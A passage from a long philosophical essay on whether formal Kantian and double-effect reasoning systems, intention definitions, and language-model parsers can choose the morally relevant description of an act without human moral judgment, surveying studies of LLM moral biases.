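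Olson's proof does not depend on who is right. If we replace "murder" with "kill" throughout the maxim and the background facts, every step still follows and the facts remain just as plausible. A person who has been killed cannot keep a job, whether or not the killing was wrong. The disagreement matters when somebody has to apply the word to a case. If a program contains "murder" instead of "kill", a user who wants to enter a mercy killing or a shot fired in war must first decide whether it was murder, and this may well require a moral judgment.

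"False promise" is easier to replace, because here it means a promise made with no intention of keeping it. But Olson explains B3 by saying that trust requires people not to *break* their promises. Someone who sincerely promises to repay a loan, then loses her job and can't, breaks a promise without having made a false one, so a programmer would have to choose between the two descriptions. "Help" may suggest approval, but people can also help someone commit a burglary. We could replace it with "give food or care to" in Olson's proof without losing anything.

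### Destroying a collection of cells

Replacing "murder" with "kill" leaves the verdict unchanged, but replacing it with "destroy a collection of cells" does not. Olson says that Karli's maxim might then be permissible, without working through the proof. Let c be the name of the particular cells that make up Jan's body. The maxim becomes

For(Does(karli, destroy(c)), HiredOver(karli, j, jan) ∧ SecurelyPoss(karli, j)),

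where j is the job. The name c appears only in the act, so FULL replaces it with "some". The universal law is

∀x∀y∀k(Wills(x, HiredOver(x, k, y) ∧ SecurelyPoss(x, k)) → ∃z Does(x, destroy(z))).

Everyone who wants to take a job ahead of a rival and hold it securely now destroys some collection of cells.

Olson's proof fails at its first inference. Someone still wants the job instead of Karli, and under the original law that person murdered her, but under the new law the person could comply by peeling a carrot, which destroys cells. The next inference also fails, because the background fact about keeping a job concerns the effects of murdering a rival, not of destroying cells. Olson's two facts therefore yield no contradiction, and FULL permits the maxim.

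A user might try to repair this by adding the missing fact:

Does(karli, destroy(c)) → Does(karli, murder(jan)).

By the closure rule, Karli now wills to murder Jan. But the new fact is about c, and c no longer appears in the universal law. The person who wants the job instead of Karli still has to destroy only *some* collection of cells, so nobody has to murder Karli and the maxim still passes. Adding the more general fact that destroying the cells of any person's body kills that person doesn't help, because the law does not imply that anyone destroys the cells of a person's body.

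FULL now prohibits Karli's act as a murder and permits it as a destruction of cells, even though its facts include that this destruction is a murder. In standard deontic logic, the prohibition on murdering Jan would extend to the destruction of c if a user entered that fact as an axiom. FULL attaches its verdicts to whole maxims and has no rule for carrying a verdict from one maxim to another.

A repair is possible if the user describes the act as destroying *Jan's* cells and writes destroy(jan). Her name is also in the purpose, so the universal law has everyone destroy the cells of every rival for a job they want to hold securely. The user must then add two general facts:

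- Destroying the cells of someone's body kills that person.
- Destroying a rival's cells secures a job only if nobody kills you.

Now someone who wants the job destroys Karli's cells and so kills her, and the contradiction returns without the word "murder". The description of the act therefore has to specify whose cells Karli destroys, but it doesn't have to include any condemnation of the act. Including Jan's name is also justified on non-moral grounds, because destroying anyone else's cells would not have removed Karli's rival.

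The repair fails when the killer's purpose does not include the victim. Kleingeld imagines a killer who wants only to remove an obstacle that happens to be a human being, such as a person in a coma whose body is in the way. "Removing an obstacle" is then an honest description of the killer's aim. Even if a user enters "kills Jan" instead, the purpose of clearing the way does not include her name. Under the resulting law, everyone who wants a clear path would kill someone, but it would not follow that anyone kills Karli or leaves her path blocked.

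Kleingeld also doubts that people who kill for convenience usually have a maxim about killing. They might just as readily injure, bankrupt or push aside whoever was in their way, so their real maxim may be to put their own interests above other people's. Like "destroys a collection of cells", that description is more general than "murder", but it still mentions other people.

Olson treats the choice of description as a serious limitation, because FULL assumes that someone has already specified the maxim properly. Olson notes that philosophers think this choice probably still requires moral intuition and judgment, and concludes that FULL reduces the moral intuition people have to encode but "may not fully remove it". Olson plans to explore Herman's solution, which would require adding rules to FULL about which features matter morally, and O'Neill's, which would require adding facts about what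 Karli intends.

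## Deriving descriptions from causes and intentions

Olson's logic prohibits Karli's murder of her rival only if the user specifies whose cells she destroys. A system that derived descriptions from the causes and order of events and the agent's purpose would depend less on the user's wording. Researchers have tried to build such systems around trolley problems, which are variations on the runaway tram case.

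### Mikhail's moral grammar

In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), the legal scholar John Mikhail models how ordinary people judge these cases. He hypothesizes that people analyze actions using an innate moral grammar, and that they are as unaware of its rules as they are of the rules of grammar when they understand a sentence.

A trolley story typically mentions a train, a switch and some people on the tracks. People's judgments seem to depend on things the story doesn't mention, such as means, side effects and battery (the legal term for harmful or unwelcome contact with a person). Mikhail infers that people convert the story into a fuller description before they judge it. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, a critical review, describes his theory as a search for principles that would assign this description mechanically.

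The description is a tree of acts. Mikhail adapts the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that one act can generate another, as flipping a switch generates turning on a light. Suppose that Hank can throw a switch to turn the trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The conversion has five steps:

1. Put the events in order. Hank throws the switch, the trolley turns and misses the five, and then it hits the man, who dies.
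2. Find the causes. "Hank kills the man" becomes "Hank does something that causes the man to die", and what he does is throw the switch.
3. Mark the effects as good or bad. A person's death is bad, and preventing a bad effect is good.
4. Infer the aims. Unless the story suggests otherwise, assume that Hank intends the good effects and not the bad ones. His end is to save the five, his means is turning the trolley, and the man's death is a side effect.
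5. Label the acts. Making the trolley hit the man without his consent is battery, and causing his death is homicide. Both labels go on a side branch of the tree, because neither act lies on the path from the switch to the rescue.

Moral rules then apply to the finished tree. One is a version of the doctrine of double effect, an old principle that harm may be permissible as a side effect but not as a means. It permits Hank to throw the switch, since the good outweighs the bad and he has no better option. It does not permit him to throw a man off a footbridge in front of the trolley, even if nothing else would stop it, because the battery is then a means and lies on the main path of the tree. Most people judge the two cases this way.

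The first two steps use only facts about time and cause, but they leave far too many descriptions. For example, throwing the switch also wears down the rails and delays the passengers. The third step uses a rule about good and bad to pick out the effects that matter. As with Lyons's criterion, someone can make that moral judgment once and apply it to many cases.

The fourth step depends on the third because the model infers Hank's aims from the value of the effects, even though the hope was that facts about his aims would fix the description. The model would not need this inference if the story included his aims, for example that he hates the man on the side track and throws the switch to kill him.

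The labels in the fifth step cause less trouble. "Homicide" can simply mean causing a person's death, and whether someone consented is usually a question of fact. Consent is harder to determine when nobody can ask the person affected. If Hank breaks a stranger's arm by shoving him out of the trolley's way, we assume the stranger would have consented, and we may base this on what a reasonable person would accept.

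Mikhail can treat all these values as data because the theory describes how people actually judge, but a programmer who wants the grammar to supply descriptions without moral judgment cannot do the same.

### Automating double effect

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalizes the doctrine as a set of conditions, most of which a theorem prover can check. An act complies if it meets all of them.

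| Condition | What someone has to enter | Value or prohibition? |
|---|---|---|
| C1. The act is not forbidden. | A ranking of acts as forbidden, neutral or obligatory | Prohibition |
| C2. The net benefit exceeds a threshold. | A number for how good or bad each effect is, and the threshold | Value |
| C3a. The agent intends only good effects. | The agent's intentions, and the numbers from C2 | Value |
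| C3b. The agent intends no bad effects. | The same | Value |
| C4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones. | Causal facts, and the numbers from C2 | Value |
| C5. The agent would rather not have to act. | What the agent would prefer if the situation were different | Neither |

The program leaves out C5, which requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. It also weakens C3a, so the agent need intend only one good effect. Every condition it checks takes a value or a prohibition as input.

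In the simulation, the trolley threatens two people, and the agent can either switch it toward a third person or push that person in front of it. Each death counts as −1, everything else as 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also give the agent a duty to save the two. The logic then uses the agent's belief that it has this duty to derive its intention to save them, so the aim again comes from a moral premise.

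Switching passes all the conditions the program checks, and pushing fails only C4. Pushing passes C1 because nobody entered it as forbidden. If a user had forbidden "killing a bystander" and entered both acts under that description, both would have failed C1. C1 therefore does not solve the problem of relevant descriptions.

C4 looks more promising because the program calculates whether an effect is a means. It deletes every fact that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. If the person on the side track is deleted, the trolley still turns and the two people survive, so that person's death is a side effect. In the case where someone is pushed, the death is a means, because nothing stops the trolley once that person is deleted.

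The program's verdict can depend on how the user names the victim, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not test. Their program calls the person on the side track P3. If we write "personOn(track2)" instead, the definition also deletes every fact that mentions track 2. The trolley then has nowhere to turn and the two people die, so the program counts the victim's death as a means and judges switching impermissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge a related weakness: the definition becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object.

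The program also needs information about what the agent intends, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that we cannot always infer this from what the agent values. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most people do not intend to win it, because they do not expect to. They also imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, although the two behave identically. They conclude that nobody can verify a system that reveals only its inputs and actions.

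### Calculating what an agent intends

Other researchers have tried to define intention precisely enough for a computer to calculate it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) starts with an agent's "epistemic state". This combines the probabilities the agent gives to different causal models of the situation with a utility function recording how much the agent values each outcome.

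Roughly, an agent intends an effect if they would have had no reason to prefer the act had that effect been guaranteed anyway. Suppose Hank values only the number of survivors:

- If he throws the switch, five people survive. If he does nothing, one survives.
- Guarantee that the five survive, and let him do nothing. All six survive, so he has no reason to throw the switch. He therefore intends to save the five.
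- Guarantee that the man on the side track dies, and let Hank do nothing. Nobody survives, so he still has a reason to throw the switch. He therefore does not intend the man's death.

The full definition averages over the causal models that Hank considers possible, and limits the alternative acts with which we compare his.

Halpern and Friedenberg returned to the subject in *Intents in Actions* (2025), a paper for a conference on AI and law. Their account also takes the agent's epistemic state as given, and Compagno and Zennaro cite it on that point in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (2026). Calculating an intention therefore requires the agent's view of the situation as an input.

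The 2018 definition uses the agent's own utilities, so a programmer can record them without endorsing them, as with the ambulance driver's view of what is important. This is an advantage over the trolley simulation, where the intention came from a duty. But the programmer still has to find out the agent's preferences.

Compagno and Zennaro suggest an experimental way to identify an aim. Smoking gives people pleasure and damages their lungs. To find out which effect someone smokes for, we can ask whether they would continue without the pleasure, and whether they would continue without the damage. This test resembles the check on details in O'Neill's solution, but it applies to effects instead of circumstances. The method does not require the agent to be rational or moral, so it could in principle identify someone who smokes to damage their lungs. But it assumes that the agent knows the true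 causal structure. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) relies instead on the agent's own beliefs about causes, which better suits agents like Oedipus, who are mistaken about what they are doing.

### The trapped explorers

Even when we know exactly what people aim at, describing their action by that aim can make it seem too innocent. In a 1967 paper on the doctrine of double effect, Philippa Foot imagined cave explorers whose leader, a fat man, is stuck in the exit while floodwater rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite. They might blow him up and say they intended only to clear the exit, and that his death was a side effect. Foot thought defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse, but would find it hard to explain how close an effect must be to an aim to count as part of it. Philosophers call this the closeness problem.

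On most definitions of intention, the explorers are telling the truth. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which agents intend an outcome if they want it, believe their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The explorers do not want the man dead, since their plan would still succeed if he survived the blast.

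Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the same result. If we guarantee the man's death but leave his body in the exit, the explorers still have a reason to use the dynamite, so they do not intend his death. The explorers also pass C4 if we record that the man is what blocks the exit. Once we delete every fact about him, the exit is clear and the others can walk out, so the program classifies his death as a side effect.

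Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, takes a solution from criminal law. In one example, the owner of a plane plants a bomb on it to collect the insurance. Two formal accounts, including Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, do not imply that he directly intends to murder the passengers and crew. Ashton adds "oblique intent", which covers side effects of what an agent directly intends. In English law, a jury may find oblique intent when the effect was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. This test covers the plane's owner and the explorers, and it depends only on what they foresaw.

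But it also covers Hank, who knows that the man on the side track will almost certainly die. If foreseeing a death counts as intending it, double effect no longer permits him to throw the switch, or anyone to cause a harm they are sure will follow. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) rejects a closure rule for intentions on similar grounds, because a logic with that rule could not separate intended consequences from side effects.

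A court can accept this result because it can excuse Hank on other grounds. *The Phantom Agent*, an article on AI and legal responsibility, argues that legal intent has never been just a description of what is in someone's mind, and calls it "a normative tool" for purposes such as allocating blame. If so, a programmer who uses the legal concept of oblique intent is also adopting a decision about whom to blame.

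Mikhail's use of battery suggests a narrower solution. The explorers clear the exit by blasting the man's body, which is battery whether or not they intend his death. Hank only turns a trolley, so the solution doesn't prohibit his act. But it also doesn't cover the plane's owner, who needs to destroy the plane but doesn't need contact with the passengers. Their deaths remain a side effect, and the bombing is impermissible only because the insurance money is a small benefit. The solution also requires someone to decide that a plan must not include contact with a person's body, which is a moral judgment even if recognizing the contact is not.

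### Knobe's chairman

All these systems determine what an agent intends before they reach a moral verdict. An experiment in Knobe's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003) suggests that people may not follow that order.

Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a short story. The vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he does not care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment suffers. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In the harm version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, whereas 23% in the help version said he helped it intentionally.

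His attitude and reason for acting are the same in both stories. Knobe found a similar difference with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he did so intentionally, compared with 30% when it took them out. Across both experiments, participants gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but 1.4 for praise. Those who gave more praise or blame were more likely to call the side effect intentional.

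Many Labs 2 (2018), a large project that repeated published psychology experiments in many countries, tested the chairman story on thousands of people and found the same asymmetry.

Its explanation is in dispute. Knobe thinks it may result from the difference in praise and blame, which would mean that people apply the concept of intentional action partly by evaluating what the agent did. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, separates explanations that appeal to this concept from those that do not. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman offered an explanation that does not. They accept what people say about the chairman, but suggest that people use "intentionally" to convey that he is to blame, and that the concept itself is not moral.

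Machery (2008), *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, explains the asymmetry without appealing to morality. In its example, a man orders the largest smoothie in a shop. In one version he learns that it comes in a special cup, and in the other that it costs a dollar more. He does not care either way. People are much more likely to say that he intentionally paid the extra dollar than that he intentionally got the cup. Machery concludes that people think an agent intentionally accepts a cost in return for a benefit, and that they treat the harm to the environment as such a cost.

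Holton (2011), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, explains the difference through norms. You can intentionally break a norm just by knowing that you are breaking it, but to comply with one intentionally you have to be guided by it. The chairman knowingly breaks a norm against harming the environment in one story and happens to comply with it in the other. This explanation requires people to recognize that a norm exists, which they could do without accepting it.

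Participants' answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* reports six studies of blame and intention. When participants could choose among several descriptions of what the agent had done, they rarely called a bad side effect intentional. They distinguished between bringing it about "knowingly" and "intentionally", even when the act was immoral. Many of Knobe's participants may therefore have chosen "intentionally" because they had no better way to say that the chairman knew what he was doing.

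Evaluation may even affect how many acts people think there are. In *The Identities of Action*, Joseph Ulatowski argues that people's value judgments about consequences influence whether they take two descriptions to refer to the same action. If so, people who disagree about the value of an effect might draw different trees for the same story.

For a programmer, the immediate risk is in collecting the data. If witnesses report that the chairman "intentionally harmed" the environment, their report may already include their disapproval, and a system that treats it as a fact about his aims would count that disapproval as evidence. A safer question is whether he would still have started the program if it had no effect on the environment. In both stories he would have, so neither the harm nor the help was his aim. But the programmer still has to choose which of the program's effects to ask about,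 and these presumably include trivial ones, such as using office paper.

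## Language models as the source of descriptions

In most of these systems, somebody has to write an act's description by hand, or at least list the events and effects it draws on. A language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to produce more text, could write the description instead. A formal system would then evaluate whatever the model wrote.

Singh proposed a design of this kind in 2022 under the name "ethics engine". It has three parts:

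1. An input parser turns an account of a situation into a maxim.
2. The theorem prover tests the maxim.
3. An output parser turns the verdict into an instruction, such as an order not to bomb the factory.

Singh built only the second part and began with an explicit moral theory, partly because programs that learn verdicts from examples often cannot produce explanations for them. An early version of one such program, Delphi, output the verdict that its user should commit genocide if doing so made everyone happy.

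If a language model parses the input, part of the system is again a program that learned from examples. Suppose the model reads about John Doe, who lies to a lender to get money, and produces the maxim "When I need money, I will ask a lender for it". A sound prover could show that this maxim passes and list every premise it used, but the list would not reveal that the model left out the lie.

### Systems that translate text into logic

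Some recent work translates rules instead of cases. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) compares language models at turning legal texts into a logic in which one rule can override another. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small language model sorted 443 rules from institutional policies by deontic type and got 86.9% right. A much simpler statistical program using word counts and six deontic markers got 90.3%. The wording of a rule apparently makes its type easy to recognize. The policy writers had also already chosen how to describe the acts their policies cover, so the translator did not have to.

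In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) worked with cases, many from medical ethics. In one, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The other premises are that you should respect autonomy and that promoting people's wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that you ought to treat him. The explanation connecting the premises to the conclusion, written in ordinary English, is that the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but the patient was not competent, so he did not make an autonomous decision.

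The system processes each case as follows:

1. A language model translates the premises, explanation and conclusion into logical formulas.
2. The system checks the syntax and makes sure that the premises do not contradict each other.
3. The theorem prover Isabelle tries to derive the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

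The best combination, GPT-4o with the standard deontic logic, produced a valid explanation in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%). The check for contradictions is a useful addition, and might have caught the inconsistent premises in Singh's proofs about joking and the murderer at the door.

The important step in the fever case is changing the description from "refuses treatment" to "refuses treatment without being competent to decide". The human-written case already included that step, so the language model did not have to find it. The model was also given the conclusion while revising. This suits a system meant to repair explanations, but it would be a serious flaw in an ethics engine. A model could reach the opposite conclusion by adding the premise that a confused patient's refusal still counts, and the prover would accept that proof too.

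The system in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) is closer to an input parser because it starts from passages of ordinary text. The language model Gemma-4 31B extracts the ethical dilemmas from a passage and encodes each as constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether constraints can all be true together. The prompt openly calls for moral judgment, since it addresses the model as an "expert moral philosopher" and calls for variables representing "key narrative constraints and moral facts".

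The prompt also includes an instruction to make the two competing duties mutually exclusive when possible, which could distort a description. A father with a starving child has a duty to feed the child and a duty not to steal, but he can fulfill both if the shopkeeper gives him bread when he asks. To make the duties mutually exclusive, the model would have to leave out that possibility.

### Finding the relevant features of a case

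An input parser has to find the morally relevant features of a situation without having them pointed out. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on this. In the first experiment, the models and members of the public responded to 12 short cases from published research. About 590 other people then saw the responses in pairs and chose which one in each pair better identified the morally salient features.

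The second experiment used 12 new cases. The researchers removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. They also added responses by professional philosophers. The table converts the estimated scores into the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's response to the one from a member of the public.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
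| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

No model beat the public on the new cases, and three did worse. The philosophers also did no better than the public. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate models' moral skill, because whoever writes a tidy case has already picked out many of the morally relevant facts. However, the differences are modest, and the comparison favored the humans, because the researchers used the best of several human responses to each case but the first response from each model.

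These models are now old, and later experiments have given mixed results. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. In cases with a clearly better option, unpleasant stories made the small model Llama 3.2 3B less likely to choose it, by more than 30% on average. Pleasant and neutral stories also had this effect, so some of the drop may have come from the extra text. On two of the three sets of cases, the stories had no significant effect on GPT-4.1, the only large model in the experiment.

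In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then asked again after adding emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated conversations. Another program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, whereas lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about.

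A stable list is not necessarily a good one, since, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, a model that gave the same generic answer to every case would get a perfect score. The choice of cases also makes the result hard to compare with the one from 2025. The researchers scored each case's wording against a dictionary of moral vocabulary, rejected cases that scored too low and preferred those that scored highest, whereas the earlier experiment had removed such language. A model might therefore do well in the new test by responding to words like "betrayed", which a drone's sensor data would not contain.

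### Rewording the question and the case

A parser is also unreliable if its output depends on how someone words the input. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call while your roommate has a serious problem. You could be asked either whether you leave the call to help or whether you stay on it rather than help. Someone who answers "no" to both questions contradicts themselves, because the first answer means staying and the second means leaving.

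Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found this pattern in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They compared the models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, according to a news report on the research, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the dilemmas, the models favored inaction more than people did. They also leaned toward "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant the same thing. A second study, with 474 people, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. Both biases persisted in the models, while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

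Other researchers found similar effects. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several causes that such experiments had mixed together. Huang gave ten newer models 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, varying the answer words, their order and whether the question was about approving or opposing an act. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and option order for −0.21.

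Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna had a bias of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed, even when the answers were just A and B. An ordinary test would have found almost no bias, since the model scored only −0.08.

The models' opinions were much steadier when they rated each option on a scale or stated a decision in their own words. The median correlation between the free-text decisions and the ratings was 0.87. This is encouraging for the hybrid design, because an input parser writes a description and doesn't have to answer yes or no.

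Huang's trials varied only the question, not the story, but a parser must also handle different accounts of the same act. Kilov and colleagues report that Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman showed in 2022 that rewording cases without changing their moral content could reverse models' ethical verdicts. A direct test would give the parser two accounts of Karli's crime, one describing it as killing Jan and the other as destroying the cells that make up Jan's body. Both contain the facts needed to work out that Jan dies, so a reliable parser should enter equivalent maxims.

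### Sanwoolu's Kantian proposal

In *Kantian Deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) argues that a language model could both form maxims and apply the universal law test to them. Kant's theory seems to exclude this because it concerns agents who have free will and give themselves the moral law. Sanwoolu agrees that AI systems are not such agents, but denies that they have to be. A child who tells the truth only by imitating or obeying a parent still acts in conformity with a moral principle, despite not yet being a full moral agent. Likewise, a machine could act in conformity with Kant's principle without deserving praise or blame.

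This argument succeeds if the aim is to constrain what a machine does, but the test still needs a maxim. Sanwoolu finds it appealing that Herman's rules of moral salience can be taught, but follows Vaccarino Bremner in doubting that they come from the moral law. Sanwoolu instead relies on practical judgment, which connects general principles with particular cases and revises each in light of the other.

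Suppose you have promised Toby $5,000 under duress. You start with the maxim of always keeping promises, notice the duress, and revise the maxim to "breaking promises made under duress is acceptable". You then test the revised maxim, but the word "acceptable" already makes it a moral verdict. A maxim in Kant's form would be "When someone has forced me to make a promise, I will break it in order to keep my money", and we would still need a reason to mention the force in it.

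Sanwoolu holds that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, have a functional equivalent of practical judgment. A transformer weighs the relations between the words in a text, so it can distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down". This is a good example of applying a concept correctly, but making the distinction requires no view about whether lying is wrong or important. Sanwoolu says the processing is not moral decision-making, so the example does not show how a transformer would choose the morally relevant description.

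To illustrate the idea, Sanwoolu told Google's model Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for the maxim and whether it could be universal. When asked for alternatives, Gemini gave three more. In shortened form, its answers were:

| Maxim | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Use an inefficient oven, even though it wastes energy | Fails |
| Use whatever appliances are available, however inefficient | Likely fails |
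| Use this oven because I cannot afford a better one | Might pass or fail |
| Use this oven once, but work toward a more sustainable solution | More likely to pass |

Sanwoolu sees sensitivity to context in the mention of Harry's means but cautions that Gemini only simulates this sensitivity. The exchange also reproduces the original problem, because Gemini supplied four descriptions of one act with different verdicts and did not determine which Harry acted on. It could not have, because the story omits his reasons. The word "inefficient" in the question had also identified the feature Gemini treated as relevant. The last maxim, like that of Milkman's man who makes one false promise in his life, limits the act to a single occasion.

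Sanwoolu suggests training a model by having it infer a Kantian agent's goals from the agent's behavior. Somebody would first have to decide whose behavior was properly Kantian. The same behavior can also fit several maxims, as when two merchants charge the same fair price for different reasons.

### Did the model learn moral judgments?

A language model can produce a description of a case that no programmer foresaw. Whether this avoids encoding moral judgment depends on what the model learned and on what someone asks it to do.

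People who write about a lying promise usually mention the lie and the money, and seldom a mole on the borrower's shoulder. A model trained on their writing learns what they consider important, much as children do in Herman's account. It will also learn a community's mistakes, so a model trained only on texts from the slaveholding town might describe the runaway as lost property.

People's ratings of a model's answers can have further effects. In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the version trained to be a chatbot strongly favored inaction and the answer "no", while the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. The company and its users presumably wanted a helpful chatbot and did not intend to favor "no". Anderson and Anderson could trace a learned principle to ethicists' verdicts,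 but nobody could list all the judgments behind a language model's choice of words.

A language model's descriptions may contain moral judgments even if every model only imitates moral judgment. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may copy the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. A printed rulebook has no commitments either, but it contains the moral judgments of the people who wrote it.

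A better reply is that much of what a language model learns is not moral. It learns how lenders respond to broken promises, why people tell lies, and which chemicals are poisonous. A programmer could use this knowledge without asking which features of a case are morally relevant. In O'Neill's solution or Hooker and Kim's, the programmer could use the parser to answer psychological questions, such as whether John Doe would have lied to pay for something other than his sister's operation. McDonald objects that a machine would need to understand human psychology, but this is less of an obstacle for current models.

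We can separate the two kinds of question by imagining that the people who wrote the training texts and rated the answers held the same factual beliefs but different moral views. The model's answer about what John Doe would have done should stay the same, but its list of morally relevant features would probably change, so producing that list draws on the moral judgments of the writers and raters.

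In practice it might not, because people's moral views can affect how they describe intentions, as may have happened in Knobe's experiment with the chairman. A model trained on human writing may have learned to describe intentions the same way. A programmer could test this by giving the model both versions of the story and comparing how it describes the chairman's aims.

A model may also word a maxim to fit the verdict people would expect, since it has learned which acts they condemn. Withholding the formal system's rules and conclusion from the model would not prevent this. Asking it narrow factual questions would help more, but someone still has to choose the questions. If the language model chooses them, it will probably ask whether the drone would have bombed the factory without a hospital next door, and not whether it would have done so if the roof had been green, because its choice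 reflects what people consider important.

The programmer could avoid it by having the model generate a question about every item in the drone's data, including the roof. The answers would then cover every distinction in the data. But if the drone's designers had labeled the hospital only as "building", the model could not generate a question about whether a hospital's presence mattered.

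## Whether choosing a description could be reduced to rules

Every attempt so far to automate the choice of a description has still required a person to choose something, such as a list of duties, a vocabulary or the labels in a drone's data. This may be because nobody has yet written good enough rules, but some philosophical arguments suggest that no rules could ever be good enough. Some of these arguments would show only that a system needs some kind of judgment, while others would show that it needs moral judgment.

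### Kant's regress of judgment

Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), distinguishes understanding, which is our capacity for rules, from judgment, which is our capacity to tell whether something falls under a rule. He argues that logic cannot give general instructions for judgment:

1. To apply a rule to a case, we have to judge whether the case falls under it.
2. Instructions for judging this would be another rule.
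3. To apply that rule, we would again have to judge whether the case falls under it.
4. If we always needed instructions, we could never begin. At some point we must apply a rule without them.

Suppose a programmer requires the maxim to mention any deception. The programmer could add that a statement is a deception if the speaker wants someone to believe a falsehood, but would then have to decide whether believing it for a minute is enough, as in the joke about winning the lottery. A further rule about duration would also need interpreting.

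Kant concludes that judgment is a talent that people can exercise but nobody can teach. A physician or a judge may know excellent rules, and even teach them well, but still misapply them, either because they lack the talent or because they have had too little practice with examples. Kant thinks examples sharpen judgment but warns that they seldom fit a rule exactly and can lead people to treat principles as rules of thumb.

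The regress applies just as much to medical rules and to the concept of a dog, which Kant describes as a rule for picturing a four-footed animal in general. So it shows only that we need a general ability to apply concepts. To conclude that we need moral judgment, one must also claim that the concepts in the rules are moral, which is plausible for "avarice" but much less so for "promise".

A running program also ends the regress. Suppose a drone's software includes a hospital in the maxim whenever an image classifier gives a building a score of at least 0.9 for "hospital". The processor's circuits compare the two numbers without needing a further rule for how to compare them. This is consistent with Kant's argument, which shows only that rules must sometimes be applied without further instructions.

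The program can still make mistakes, such as leaving out a building that scores 0.89 but is full of patients. Lowering the threshold will catch more real hospitals, but will also misclassify more warehouses as hospitals. The best threshold therefore depends on how much worse it is to bomb patients than to spare a warehouse, which is a moral judgment. A system that accepted probabilities could postpone this choice, but Singh's and Olson's systems accept only sentences without probabilities. The need for moral judgment here comes from the consequences of error, and Kant's regress does not establish it.

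### The ugly duckling theorem

A program might try to choose descriptions by similarity, for example by classing a new statement as a lie if it resembles known lies more than it resembles honest statements. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem makes this harder, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out the proof and the ways to resist that conclusion.

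Suppose a system records only whether a statement is a lie and whether someone made it on a Tuesday. There are then four types of statement:

- A: a lie on a Tuesday;
- B: a lie on another day;
- C: an honest statement on a Tuesday;
- D: an honest statement on another day.

A predicate is either true or false of each of the four types, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible predicates, including one that is true of all four and one that is true of none. "Is a lie", for example, is true of A and B and false of the other two.

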